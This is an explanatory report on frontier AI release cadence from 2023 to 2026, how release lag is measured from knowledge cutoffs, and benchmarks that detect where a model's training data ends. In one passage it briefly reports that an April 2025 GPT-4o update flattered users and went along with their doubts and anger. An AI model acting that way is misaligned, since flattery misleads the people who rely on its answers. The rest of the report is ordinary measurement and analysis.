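# How often frontier AI models are updated, and how long new data takes to reach them

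## What counts as a new model version and how lag is measured

A large language model is a program that writes text by predicting what comes next, one small piece at a time. Its knowledge and behaviour depend on its weights, a very large set of numbers that the developer adjusts during training. The main developers, including OpenAI (maker of ChatGPT), Anthropic (maker of Claude) and the Chinese company DeepSeek, usually update their models in batches. They collect data, then train, test and release a new version, and the version in use stays the same in the meantime.

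The cycle takes months, so a new model is already somewhat out of date when it is released, and it falls further behind until a successor replaces it. This lag is complicated to calculate because developers give a model several dates and sometimes use the same name for several models.

### From data to release

Training begins with pretraining, a long stage in which the model practises prediction on general text. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of predicting the missing last word in a sentence about a woman who, instead of turning left, turned somewhere else. Early guesses are close to random, but they improve as training repeatedly makes slight changes to the weights over millions of sentences. This stage produces the base model. The base model contains no list of facts that someone could add to, so getting newer knowledge into the weights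 means training them further.

Post-training is everything that comes after pre-training. It turns a base model, which only continues text, into an assistant that answers questions and carries out tasks. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes two steps. In supervised fine-tuning, the model trains on examples of good answers written by people or earlier systems. In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers to prompts, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals can reflect whether an answer is correct or safe, or whether users liked it.

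The candidate then goes through tests. For ChatGPT in 2025, OpenAI's tests included automated checks of mathematics, coding and conversation, hands-on sessions with experienced staff, safety evaluations, and finally a trial with a small number of users. This testing happens after most of the data has been collected, which is one reason even a new model lacks recent information.

A model's weights stay fixed after release, even while it works on tasks such as fixing someone's code. The developer runs many copies of the model at once, and all the running copies of its models make up its fleet.

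A developer can release a new version without training a new base model. In a post-training refresh, the developer takes an existing base model and post-trains it again. OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024 and had made five major updates to it in ChatGPT by early May 2025. The updates focused on personality and helpfulness, and each involved new post-training.

### Versions, checkpoints, snapshots and aliases

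In this report, a model version is a model with its own public name or number, such as GPT-5.2, and a checkpoint is one saved state of a model's weights. Versions and checkpoints often don't correspond one to one. In May 2026, OpenAI announced in its release notes that it was updating GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT and the API, but it kept the same name. The announcement distinguishes this from a silent update, which is made without notice at the time. Two versions can also share the same weights, as Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do. Anthropic released Fable 5 generally, with extra safeguards against misuse in cybersecurity and biology, and kept Mythos 5 for vetted partners.

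Programmers choose a model by putting an identifier in each request. Some identifiers are snapshots, each fixed to one checkpoint, while others are aliases, which the model's developer can point to a new checkpoint. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* lists `claude-sonnet-4-5-20250929` as a snapshot, with its date at the end, and `claude-sonnet-4-5` as an alias for the most recent dated snapshot of that version. According to the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Models overview*, the company typically moved its aliases to a new snapshot within a week of its release.

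From the Claude 4.6 generation onward, model names no longer include a date, so `claude-sonnet-4-6` looks like an alias but is a snapshot. Anthropic says it does not change the weights or configuration behind an existing identifier and ships any update under a new one. OpenAI's developer page *GPT-6 Astra* likewise lists a single snapshot, under the undated name `gpt-6-astra`. In the past, OpenAI's undated `gpt-4` pointed to the latest version, and OpenAI offered `gpt-4-0314` to anyone who wanted a stable model, according to a 2023 statement quoted in the OpenAI developer forum thread *Realtime floating tag does not point to the newest model*.

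The form of a model's name is a poor guide to whether its weights can change, so anyone who counts releases has to state what counts as one. Up to May 2025, GPT-4o is one release if only names count, and at least six if OpenAI's major updates count too.

### Cutoff, lag and interval

The knowledge cutoff is the date that a developer gives as the end of a model's training data or of its reliable knowledge. Those are two different things. Anthropic's *Choosing a model* separates a training data cutoff, which describes the broader range of data used, from a reliable knowledge cutoff, the date through which the model's knowledge is "most extensive and reliable". For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the first was July 2025 and the second January 2025. (Researchers can also test where a model's knowledge ends. The date they find is its effective cutoff, and it can differ from subject to subject.)

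Release lag is the time from a model's knowledge cutoff to its public release. It can vary greatly depending on which cutoff is used. Sonnet 4.5's snapshot identifier is dated 29 September 2025, about two months after its training data cutoff and about eight months after its reliable knowledge cutoff. Measuring one developer's lag from the training data cutoff and another's from the reliable knowledge cutoff would make the lags look different even if they were the same.

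The release interval is the time between two successive releases, whichever rule is used to count them. Models released at short intervals can still be trained on very old data. The following timeline is hypothetical.

| Version | Release | Knowledge cutoff | Release lag | Last user feedback in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 1 July 2025 | 31 December 2024 | 6 months | 31 May 2025 |
| 1.1 | 1 September 2025 | 31 December 2024 | 8 months | 31 July 2025 |
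| 1.2 | 1 November 2025 | 31 December 2024 | 10 months | 30 September 2025 |
| 1.3 | 1 January 2026 | 31 December 2024 | 12 months | 30 November 2025 |
| 2.0 | 1 March 2026 | 30 September 2025 | 5 months | 31 January 2026 |

The developer releases a new version every two months. But 1.1, 1.2 and 1.3 are post-training refreshes of one base model, so the cutoff stays the same and the lag doubles. Version 2.0, eight months after 1.0, is the first cutoff-advancing release, meaning its stated cutoff is later than its predecessor's. On 28 February 2026, the newest available model is two months old and its cutoff is fourteen months old.

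How long an event takes to reach the model's weights depends on when it happens. An election on 15 January 2025 just misses the first cutoff and enters the weights thirteen and a half months later, with 2.0. An election on 15 September 2025 enters with the same release, after only five and a half months. The average delay can be calculated from the lag and the spacing of the cutoffs. A user's complaint on 10 July 2025 about a recurring mistake in code the model writes can have an effect sooner, because it can help train 1.1, which is released less than eight weeks later.

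Consecutive releases sometimes share a training data cutoff. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* gives January 2026 as the end of the data for Claude Opus 4.7, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5.

### Training data newer than the cutoff

A user's complaint about code can reach a model before news of an earlier election does, because a knowledge cutoff describes what the model knows about the world, and much post-training data has little to do with that. A thumbs-down on a rude answer contains almost no news, and a mathematics problem with a checkable solution, suited to reinforcement learning, could date from any year. Training on such material can change a model's manner or skill while barely changing its knowledge of current events. Skill and knowledge aren't fully separate, since a coding exercise built on last month's software also teaches the model that the software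 exists.

Developers sometimes give a cutoff date for only part of a model's training data. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* quotes Anthropic's description of the data for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. The description gives a date of March 2025 for public information from the internet, but no date for data from contractors, data from users who had opted in, or data that Anthropic generated itself.

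Better evidence has since become available under European law, which requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form for this summary. The form covers every stage from pretraining to fine-tuning and includes a field for the latest date the provider collected any of the data.

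OpenAI gives developers a knowledge cutoff of 30 April 2026 for GPT-6 Astra, but some of the model's training data may be months newer. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) puts the end of the web crawl at about May 2026 and describes some data as "collected no later than 6 August 2026". The model went on the European market on 3 September, so its release lag is a little over four months, while its newest training data may have been only four weeks old. The sources in the summary include interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, OpenAI's coding product, as well as synthetic data from earlier GPT models and commissioned examples of professional work. The summary does not date each source separately, so it is unclear which of them ran into August.

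For other models, the gap between the end of the crawl and the latest data is smaller or absent. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) says the crawl ended in December 2025 and the latest data is from February 2026. The model was released on 23 April 2026. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) gives August 2025 for both dates, and that model was released on 11 December 2025, so OpenAI does not always add later data after the crawl ends.

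The cutoff for Claude Opus 5 is less clear. The news article *Claude Debuts Another Opus* gives it as May 2026, but Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) reports some data arriving as late as July, the month of release. The training data also includes prompts and preference data for reinforcement learning, and chats and coding sessions from users who allowed it. But the stated period of web crawling also runs to July, so the late data may include ordinary web pages.

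These summaries contain little detail. The AI Accountability Lab in Dublin graded 38 of them, mostly giving a C for transparency and between C-minus and D for usefulness (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*, 2026). They show that data can enter training after the stated cutoff, but not how much did or what difference it made.

### Changing the product without changing the weights

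People usually use a model through a product built around its weights, and the developer can change the product's answers at any time without training anything.

Search is the most familiar way to give a model information from after its knowledge cutoff. OpenAI lists web search and file search among the tools that GPT-6 Astra supports, separately from its cutoff. A model whose data ends in April can describe an event from yesterday if the product fetches an article about it and adds the text to the model's context. This doesn't change the model's weights, so the article has to be fetched again when another copy gets the same question. The European Commission makes the same distinction by not requiring the mandatory parts of the summary to cover material that a model retrieves while running, unless the model "actively learns" from it.

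Memory works in a similar way. The product saves notes about a user and adds them to later conversations, so the answers change only for that user.

A system prompt is a standing instruction that the developer puts before every conversation, and it can have a large effect. Anthropic (2026) measured how often Claude Sonnet 5.5 acknowledges other points of view when it answers political questions. It did so 41.4% of the time through the API with no added instructions, and 60.2% of the time on claude.ai, where the system prompt asks for even-handedness.

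A prompt is also much quicker to change than a model. In late April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o and found within days that the new version flattered users and went along with their doubts and anger. It changed the system prompt late on Sunday night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours even though those weights already existed. Training new weights takes longer still. When tests of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 showed that some responses to users who talked about suicide and self-harm had got worse, Anthropic dealt with most of the problem through the claude.ai system prompt and left changes to training for future releases.

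The software that serves a model can change too. Anthropic warns that updates to its request router, safety classifiers or sampling logic (the rules for choosing each next word from the model's predictions) occasionally cause small differences in behaviour under an unchanged identifier. A change in Claude's behaviour therefore does not by itself show that Anthropic retrained it.

Both kinds of change matter to users, but they spread information differently. Search gives every copy access to what somebody has published, but not to a method that one copy worked out in a private session on a company's own code. Memory may keep that method for the same customer. A system prompt reaches everyone at once, but space is limited, and someone has to know the lesson already and write it down. A large and varied body of experience can change every copy only through training.

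Developers do train on such experience. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, ChatGPT improves by further training on people's conversations with it, unless they opt out. Deployment-era data is anything that dates from after a model or its predecessor went into use, including these conversations, feedback and records of agents at work. A piece of this data reaches other copies only if the developer selects it and trains on it, and the resulting model passes the tests before release. Users then take time to move to the new version, which is the adoption lag. If a developer publishes a model's weights, outsiders can also make derivatives, which are models that they fine-tune, merge or compress from the original on their own schedule.

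The question is how long all this takes: how soon does what one copy meets become available to all?

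## How often developers released new models, 2023 to 2026

Part of the delay is the wait for the developer's next release, and that wait has become much shorter. OpenAI launched new general-purpose models on two days in 2023 and on ten days in 2026 up to mid-November. Anthropic went from three days to twelve. But most of the increase since 2025 came from smaller or cheaper models, and each company's best model improved only slightly more often than before.

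### Counts for the whole industry

Keenable's *From one frontier model every 17 days to one every 4* (2026), a report that a search tool generated automatically, draws on a public tracker of language models from ten developers. The tracker lists 21 releases in 2023, 55 in 2024 and 84 in 2025, or one every 17 days, then every seven, then every four. It lists another 55 in 2026 up to 31 July, a pace of about 94 a year. On this count, annual growth in releases has slowed from 53% in 2025 to roughly 12% in 2026.

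A narrower count shows much less slowing. Segreto (2026), in *The Release Clock*, counted only flagship text and reasoning models from seven developers, and treated a family of models launched on the same day as one release. He found 8 in 2023, 12 in 2024, 24 in 2025 and 23 between January and mid-July 2026. The average gap between releases fell from 38 days to 8.

Some of that fall comes from new competitors entering. If three companies each release a model every 60 days, a new model appears every 20 days on average. With six companies, one appears every 10 days, even though no company has sped up. Segreto thinks this effect largely explains the industry-wide figure, but his figures for single companies suggest that it matters less after 2024. Between 2024 and the first half of 2026, the industry's average gap between releases shrank by a factor of 3.6. OpenAI's shrank by a factor of 2.9,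 from 103 days to 35, and Anthropic's by a factor of 4, from 116 to 29.

Totals depend even more on the rule for what counts as a release. SwiftAlerts' *Plotting AI model release cadence* (2026) counts 44 releases from five developers between the start of 2023 and June 2026, leaving out point releases and minor checkpoints. *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (2026), a report in the Indian newspaper Amar Ujala, also counts 44, but from four developers and for 2026 alone, up to 18 November. The SwiftAlerts rule is looser than it sounds, since its examples of major releases include GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8.

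### A count from the developers' own notes

The count below uses one rule for OpenAI and Anthropic. A launch is a day on which the developer first offered the public at least one general-purpose text model under a new name or number. The rule leaves out:

- models for images, sound or video
- versions specialised for coding, cybersecurity, biology or research
- "pro" versions, which spend more computing power on each answer
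- open-weight models, and models that only vetted customers can use
- new snapshots under an existing name.

Release notes need this filtering. In late 2025, Google announced a new image model, better text-to-speech models and several shutdowns in its Gemini API notes. Tech Dev Notes' *Release notes* (2026), a copy of Google's developer documentation, lists both `gemini-3.1-flash-lite-preview` and `gemini-3.1-flash-lite`, which count once because they are a preview and its finished version. The exception is OpenAI's o1, which counts separately from o1-preview because it was a much stronger model.

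OpenAI's dates come from its *Changelog* (2026), which starts in October 2023, and Anthropic's come from its *Release notes* (2026), which start in August 2025. Most earlier dates come from a table by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, and the latest ones come from TecAdmin (2026), a technical website. Each year's average covers the gaps that ended in that year.

| Year | OpenAI launches | Average gap | Anthropic launches | Average gap | Google models | Days per model |
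|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 2 | 237 days | 3 | 126 days | – | – |
| 2024 | 4 | 102 days | 4 | 84 days | 3 | 122 |
| 2025 | 7 | 51 days | 6 | 66 days | 7 | 52 |
| 2026, to 18 November | 10 | 34 days | 12 | 29 days | 11 | 29 |

The Google columns are rougher because they count models instead of launch days, using Epoch's table up to 2025 and Amar Ujala's list for 2026. Amar Ujala's list includes two models from Google's cheap Flash-Lite line, while Epoch's table includes none. Excluding Flash-Lite, the increase is from seven to nine. Other sources disagree on whether Google's releases sped up. Segreto found that the gap between Google's flagship models had widened in the first half of 2026, while SwiftAlerts reports that releases sped up sharply in the second quarter after a nearly flat 2025.

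The number of launches depends heavily on the counting rule. Under the rule above, OpenAI has ten in 2026. Amar Ujala, which counts each model in a family separately and includes a coding model, lists fourteen. OpenAI also announced seven times between February and October that it had pointed one of its chat aliases at a newer model, and including those changes raises the total from ten to seventeen. Counting only launches of a new best model gives five.

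October and November were busy under any of these rules. Anthropic launched Claude Haiku 5.5, its small model, on 7 October. Google released Gemini 4 Argon on 13 October, and OpenAI released GPT-6.1 Terra on 26 October. Meta released its Muse Wonder models during the same period, according to PYMNTS's *Meta Raises Its AI Game as Google Opens Gemini 4 Argon*.

All three of the largest American developers then released new top models within ten days. TecAdmin lists Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November, Gemini 4 Carbon on the 10th, Gemini 4 Hydrogen on the 12th, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on the 17th, and Gemini 4 Neon on the 18th. The Chinese company Alibaba released Qwen4-Max on the 16th.

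A model can become unavailable soon after launch. Anthropic suspended access to Claude Fable 5 on 12 June, three days after launching it, and restored access on 1 July.

### How often a release took the lead

Another count includes only models that beat all earlier ones. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many tests into one score. In Epoch's table, which runs to December 2025, the record score rose on one date in 2023, when OpenAI released GPT-4, on six dates in 2024 and on six in 2025. Epoch's scores vary a little between editions, and its later figures show seven dates for 2025 and six between January and 3 September 2026, when GPT-6 Astra came out.

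The number of record-setting dates barely changed between 2024 and 2025, while Segreto's flagship count doubled. Most of the added flagships did not take the lead. Anthropic, for example, held the record on this index once, for 40 days in early 2024 with Claude 3 Opus, and none of its six launches in 2025 regained it. In November 2026, Gemini 4 Neon came third on a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis, according to Google's own figures.

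In the same table, GPT-4 led for 352 days. The next eleven leaders held the record for between 7 and 113 days each, with a median of 55. Gemini 3 Pro then took it in November 2025. OpenAI held the record for about five-sixths of the time between March 2023 and November 2025, often by replacing its own model.

These durations are approximate. Epoch dates Claude 3 Opus to 29 February 2024, but Fortune (2024) reports that the Claude 3 family launched in March. Epoch also dates the March 2025 version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to 9 April, which probably makes that model's seven-day lead too short. Some records also beat the previous one by too little to mean much. GPT-5 Pro took the lead from GPT-5 with a score of 150.33 against 150.00, but Epoch's uncertainty range for GPT-5 Pro is 148.0 to 152.5.

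The average gap between record-setting models also depends on the index used. Keenable averaged the last five gaps on an index published by temperature2. The average was 147 days at the end of 2024, 16 at the end of 2025 and 28 in July 2026. The same calculation on Epoch's table gives 58 days at the end of 2024 and 45 at the end of 2025. The average therefore fell by about nine-tenths during 2025 on temperature2's index, but by less than a quarter on Epoch's.

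### More tiers

Developers now sell several models at different prices, and a company that adds a tier will launch more models even if it builds its best model no faster. In 2025 Anthropic had three tiers: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus, from cheapest to most capable. In June 2026 it added a fourth tier above Opus with Claude Fable 5, which it described as more capable than any model it had previously made generally available. OpenAI split its line into Astra, Sol, Terra and Luna, and Google replaced its Pro and Flash names with Carbon, Neon, Argon and Hydrogen.

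The next table separates the 2026 launches that gave a developer a new best general model from those that didn't, based mainly on the developers' own descriptions.

| Developer | New best model | Other launches |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.4 (5 March), GPT-5.5 (24 April), GPT-5.6 (9 July), GPT-6 Astra (3 September), GPT-6.2 (17 November) | GPT-5.3 Instant (3 March), GPT-5.4 mini and nano (17 March), GPT-6 Sol and Luna (22 September), GPT-6.1 Sol (29 September), GPT-6.1 Terra (26 October) |
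| Anthropic | Opus 4.6 (5 February), Opus 4.7 (16 April), Opus 4.8 (28 May), Fable 5 (9 June), Fable 5.1 (1 September), Fable 5.2 (9 November) | Sonnet 4.6 (17 February), Sonnet 5 (30 June), Opus 5 (24 July), Opus 5.5 (22 September), Sonnet 5.5 (28 September), Haiku 5.5 (7 October) |

Anthropic's launches doubled from six in 2025 to twelve in 2026, but the number that brought a new best model rose only from five to six. OpenAI's launches rose from seven to ten, and the number that brought a new best model rose from four to five. A few of these classifications are debatable. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 matches Fable 5.1 on most work, and OpenAI called GPT-4.5 its most capable chat model in February 2025, although Epoch scores it below o1. Reclassifying either model would not change the overall pattern.

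Sullivan (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a September article for the business magazine Fast Company. He found that Anthropic had released a flagship every 46 days in the first half of 2026 and every 26 days so far in the second half. OpenAI had slowed slightly, from one every 46 days to one every 51. The time between wholly new flagships had changed little at either company. He wrote that many of the releases repackaged the abilities of an earlier flagship, often at a different price.

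Sullivan's second half covered only twelve weeks, so a single launch could have moved his averages by several days. If we add launches up to mid-November and apply the broader rule used here, Anthropic's average gap is 36 days in the first half and 22 in the second, while OpenAI's is about 34 in both. The contrast between the companies remains, but OpenAI no longer appears to be slowing.

The gaps between new best models also show no clear trend over the year. OpenAI's gaps, starting from GPT-5.2 in December 2025, were 84, 50, 76, 56 and 75 days. Anthropic's, starting from Opus 4.5 in November 2025, were 73, 70, 42, 12, 84 and 69 days. The 12-day gap was between Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, which opened Anthropic's new tier.

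The number of launches rises further when a developer releases a model's tiers on separate days. OpenAI released GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano in a single launch in August 2025, but the GPT-6 tiers count as two launches because GPT-6 Astra came out nineteen days before GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna.

### Competition

Competition gives developers a reason to release whatever is ready. Arun Chandrasekaran, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, told Sullivan that AI companies time releases to protect market share, win business customers and shape investors' expectations. Arnal Dayaratna of IDC, another research firm, cited a better understanding of what customers want and pressure from developers of open models. OpenAI and Anthropic both plan to sell shares to the public within the next year. Harrison Rolfes of PitchBook, which analyses private companies, said they must first show that their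 spending produces a steady stream of models, not just one breakthrough.

Some outside commentators see a slow release schedule as a weakness. Constellation Research wrote in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that OpenAI had fallen behind the "breakneck pace" of its rivals.

Close launch dates are limited evidence that one developer was responding to another. OpenAI and Anthropic both launched models on 22 September 2026, but if ten launch days at one company and twelve at the other were spread at random over the year's working days, the chance of at least one shared date would be about 40%. The November cluster, in which four large developers released important models within ten days, is more suggestive. Even so, a company can bring a launch forward to answer a rival only if its model is nearly finished.

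Competition was also strong well before releases reached their present pace. In June 2024, when OpenAI's average gap between releases was about three times as long as in 2026, Fortune described how hard it was for AI companies to build a product advantage that lasted more than a few weeks. Rivalry alone therefore doesn't explain the faster pace, but it may explain why developers began to release improvements in smaller steps and to compete at every price.

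A developer that used to save its improvements for an annual flagship can shorten the gaps between its releases a lot by releasing each improvement when it is ready. Segreto points out that a developer can make this switch only once, and after that it needs some other way to speed up.

### Faster training

The remaining explanation is that developers are building models faster, perhaps with the help of their own AI. Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, argued in June 2026 that if even weak self-improvement were possible, companies that had it should release products and models more often. He thought this was happening only at Anthropic and OpenAI.

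SwiftAlerts checked the claim against its own count and found that the yearly release rate had roughly tripled at Anthropic and more than doubled at OpenAI. Google's rate had been flat until a burst of releases in 2026, DeepSeek's was steady, and Meta had released no models that SwiftAlerts counted in the past year. SwiftAlerts described a possible loop in which engineers use Claude Code or Codex to build the software that trains and tests the next model. It also acknowledged that more money, better management or a decision to release more often would produce the same pattern.

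Later releases have weakened the second half of Mollick's claim. Google launched four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and Amar Ujala counts seven Meta models in 2026. If a fast release schedule is a sign of self-improvement, more companies now show that sign.

The timing also fits poorly. Sullivan reports that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development work in August 2026. He also writes that until June, agents at OpenAI ran for fewer total hours than people worked, and that by mid-August they ran for 3.1 days for every human working day. But OpenAI's average gap between releases had already halved during 2025, before its agents were doing that much, and it did not shorten between the first and second halves of 2026. It may be too early to see the effect, since work done in August could go into models that come out months later.

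There is some evidence that models have improved faster, but that doesn't necessarily mean developers released them more often. Epoch found that the best score on its index rose almost twice as fast over the two years to the end of 2025 as over the two years before. It noted that the acceleration roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models and greater use of reinforcement learning, which doesn't require a new base model.

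The time between releases doesn't show how long each model took to build, because developers work on several at once. OpenAI launched GPT-6.1 Sol one week after GPT-6 Sol, and the two were almost certainly in development together. If each model takes eight months from the end of data collection to release, a company that starts a new one every four months will release one every four months. If the company hires more people, buys more computers and starts one every two months, it will release one every two months, but each model's newest data will still be eight months old at release.

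## Two tests of where a model's training data ends

A release lag is only as accurate as the training cutoff it is measured from, and developers rarely publish enough for anyone to check that date directly. Researchers have mainly tested it indirectly, either by measuring how well a model predicts older and newer versions of the same document or by asking it about dated news events. Both tests often give an earlier date than the developer does.

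### Old and new versions of the same page

In *Dated Data*, Cheng, Marone and colleagues (2024) used Wikipedia because its pages change constantly and the site keeps every old version. They collected monthly versions of about 5,000 of the most edited pages, from April 2016 to April 2023, and measured how well language models predicted the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of each version.

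Their measure was perplexity. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log p(token | earlier tokens) )

where p is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10. If it gives each one a probability of one half, the perplexity is 2. Lower is better, and a model usually does better on text that it saw in training. Suppose a football club's page names one manager in 2019 and another in 2022. A model that trained mostly on the 2019 version will predict the first name more easily.

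For each month, Cheng and colleagues dropped the highest and lowest 2.5% of the perplexities and averaged the rest. The month with the lowest average is the model's effective cutoff for Wikipedia. They also tested some models on New York Times articles, 500 from each month between January 2016 and July 2020. News articles have no monthly versions, so they looked instead for a rise in perplexity where the training articles ran out.

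The test worked well on GPT-Neo, GPT-J and Pythia, which are open models trained on a public dataset called the Pile. Their perplexity on Wikipedia was lowest for March 2020, the date of the Pile's Wikipedia copy. Their perplexity on news rose from early 2020 onward, when the Pile's web pages end.

Newer models did not match their stated dates. RedPajama's training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023, but the model best fitted Wikipedia versions from mid-2019. FalconRW had web data up to February 2023 but best fitted versions from around January 2020. Model size did not explain the mismatch, since large and small models within each of the Pythia and LLaMA families best fitted versions from the same date.

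### Why old text wins

To find the cause, Cheng and colleagues searched nearly 4 trillion tokens of training data for copies of the Wikipedia pages and matched each copy to the closest monthly version. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in RedPajama's data were versions from before 2023.

Many of them came from Common Crawl, a public archive that copies large parts of the web in batches called dumps. A 2023 dump also contains pages that have been online for years, including other sites' copies of Wikipedia articles from as far back as 2016. A developer who combines several dumps can collect the same old page several times, while a page published last month appears only in the latest dump.

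Developers try to remove duplicates, but their filters miss many. C4, another widely used web dataset, had two copies of the article on Natalie Portman that differed only in their spacing. RedPajama's data had ten copies of the article on Adam Sandler. The makers of FalconRW excluded wikipedia.org, but copies of its articles came in from other websites.

Deliberate duplicates can instead make the effective cutoff later. The Pile includes its March 2020 copy of Wikipedia three times. For a version of Pythia trained on the Pile without duplicates, the sharp minimum at March 2020 disappeared and the effective cutoff moved earlier.

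This kind of effective cutoff is the date of the text that a model fits best, though the model may still be able to answer questions about much later events. It is a poor estimate of where the data ends. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, 2026) compared it with the known cutoffs of 13 base models and found that it was off by 2.71 years on average.

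Their own test used verb tense. After "In 1960 there", a model favours "was", but if the year is far in the future, it favours "will". The first year for which a model no longer favoured the past tense was within 0.85 years of its true cutoff on average. This is still too imprecise to measure a lag of a few months, but it shows that these models had learned from more recent text than the Wikipedia test detects.

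### Questions about dated news

The perplexity test needs the probability of every token, which limits it mostly to open models. The benchmark in *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) needs only a model's answers, so it also works on closed models such as Claude.

Pęzik and colleagues sampled about 80,000 news items from 2021 to 2025 and used a DeepSeek model to turn them into about 8,400 candidate questions. From these they picked by hand 1,713 questions, about seven a week, that nobody could have answered reliably before the event. "On what date did Adan Canto pass away?" qualified, but a question about the date of Cinco de Mayo didn't. They prompted each model to write "I don't know" rather than speculate.

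The same DeepSeek model graded the answers. An answer scored 0 if it had nothing in common with the reference answer, 1 if it matched partly and 2 if it matched fully. On a sample of 500 questions, the grades agreed well with those of two human annotators (Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement beyond chance, was 0.81 and 0.83).

If a model's data ends in a certain month, its scores should drop around then. To find the drop, Pęzik and colleagues used the PELT algorithm, which divides a series into segments at change points. It finds the division that minimizes the segments' total misfit to the scores plus a fixed penalty for each change point. Without the penalty, the best division would put every score in its own segment.

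The calculation can be done by hand on a few months of data. On the *LLMLagBench* leaderboard of Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, the monthly average scores of xAI's Grok-3 from September 2024 to April 2025 are 1.60, 1.71, 1.61, 1.03, 0.11, 0.05, 0.14 and 0.03. In the table below, misfit is the sum of squared distances from each segment's mean, and the penalty is 0.5.

| Change points | Misfit | Misfit plus penalty |
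|---|---|---|
| None | 4.24 | 4.24 |
| After November | 0.73 | 1.23 |
| After December | 0.29 | 0.79 |
| After January | 1.81 | 2.31 |
| After November and after December | 0.02 | 1.02 |

A single change after December has the lowest total. The full benchmark, which uses the scores for individual questions, puts Grok-3's change point at 16 December 2024. But if the penalty in the example were 0.2, two change points would have the lowest total, at 0.42 compared with 0.49 for one. The number of cutoffs a model appears to have therefore depends partly on the size of the penalty.

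### Stated, self-reported and detected cutoffs

The paper covers 35 models. These six show the range of results.

| Model | Developer's cutoff | Model's own answer | Detected change points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024 snapshot) | October 2023 | October 2023 | October 2023 |
| Grok-4 | November 2024 | late 2023 | November 2024, January 2025 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | January 2025 | April 2024 | February 2023, December 2024 |
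| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | July 2024 | March 2024, June 2024 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | December 2023 | December 2023 | March 2023 |
| gpt-oss-120b | July 2024 | September 2021 | September 2023 |

For 22 of the 35 models, the paper gives a single stated cutoff and at least one change point. The last change point is within three months of the stated cutoff for 12 models, at least five months before it for nine, and seven months after it for GPT-3.5 Turbo. The test can also date models whose developers state no cutoff, such as DeepSeek's, which all show a drop in July 2024.

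Some of the early dates probably reflect the size of the model more than the age of its data. Google gives the same cutoff for the 27-billion- and 4-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, but the last detected drop is in May 2024 for the larger model and January 2024 for the smaller. For Llama 3.1, the last drop comes six months later in the 70-billion-parameter model than in the 8-billion-parameter model. A small model retains fewer facts from the same text, and the facts it fails to retain are likely to be those the text mentions only a few times.

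Refusals also complicate the result, because post-training can teach a model to decline questions about events after a certain date even if its pretraining data covered them. Claude Sonnet 4 refused 95% of questions after its last change point, and gpt-oss-120b refused 32%. Pęzik and colleagues track refusals for this reason, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model lacks the fact.

The cutoff a model gives for itself is the least reliable of the three dates. Of the same 22 models, 16 gave an earlier cutoff than their developer did, and none gave a later one. At least nine of the 16 gave a date more than a year before the developer's.

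An experiment by van Adrichem and colleagues suggests why. They fine-tuned a small open model, OLMo 2 1B, on example conversations in which they shifted every year by the same amount. After a shift of 200 years, the model gave the current year as 2223, while its grammar still implied 2022. They asked about the current year, not the cutoff, but a model could easily pick up a cutoff date in the same way. Both gpt-oss models, OpenChat 3.5 and Gemini 2.0 Flash (in one of its two answers) gave September 2021, GPT-3.5 Turbo's cutoff. These models may have learned it from old ChatGPT transcripts, though the benchmark can't confirm this.

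A correct answer proves little either, because a developer can put the date in the system prompt or the fine-tuning data. For the same reason, a change in the date a model gives is weak evidence that its pretraining data has changed.

### Models with two cutoffs

Twenty-one of the 35 models have two change points, and one has three. Claude Sonnet 4 averages 1.25 on events before February 2023, 0.93 from then until December 2024, and 0.05 afterwards. Pęzik and colleagues suggest that such a model was first pretrained on data up to early 2023 and later trained on a smaller amount of newer text.

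Training in stages can have an effect like this. OLMo 2's pretraining has two stages, the second on a smaller and more carefully chosen set of text. The year implied by its grammar was 2021 or 2022 after the first stage, depending on the model's size, and 2023 or 2024 after the second.

But eleven models from nine developers have their first change point between 19 and 26 February 2023, and it is unlikely that nine companies all ended a stage of training in the same week. The questions may be part of the explanation. Claude Opus 4.5, whose data runs well into 2025, fell from 1.71 on February 2023 questions to 1.11 on March questions, then recovered to 1.43 in April. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 1.46 to 0.68 and was back at 1.36 by May. Scores would not recover if the data had really ended. There are only about 30 questions a month, so a few hard ones can move the average a lot.

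Two change points can also come from one gradual decline, because PELT fits a slope as a series of steps. GPT-5, for example, has a stated cutoff of 30 September 2024 and detected change points in June and October of that year. Its scores fell from 1.46 in June to 0.91 in July, 0.51 in September and 0.03 in December, with no clear plateau.

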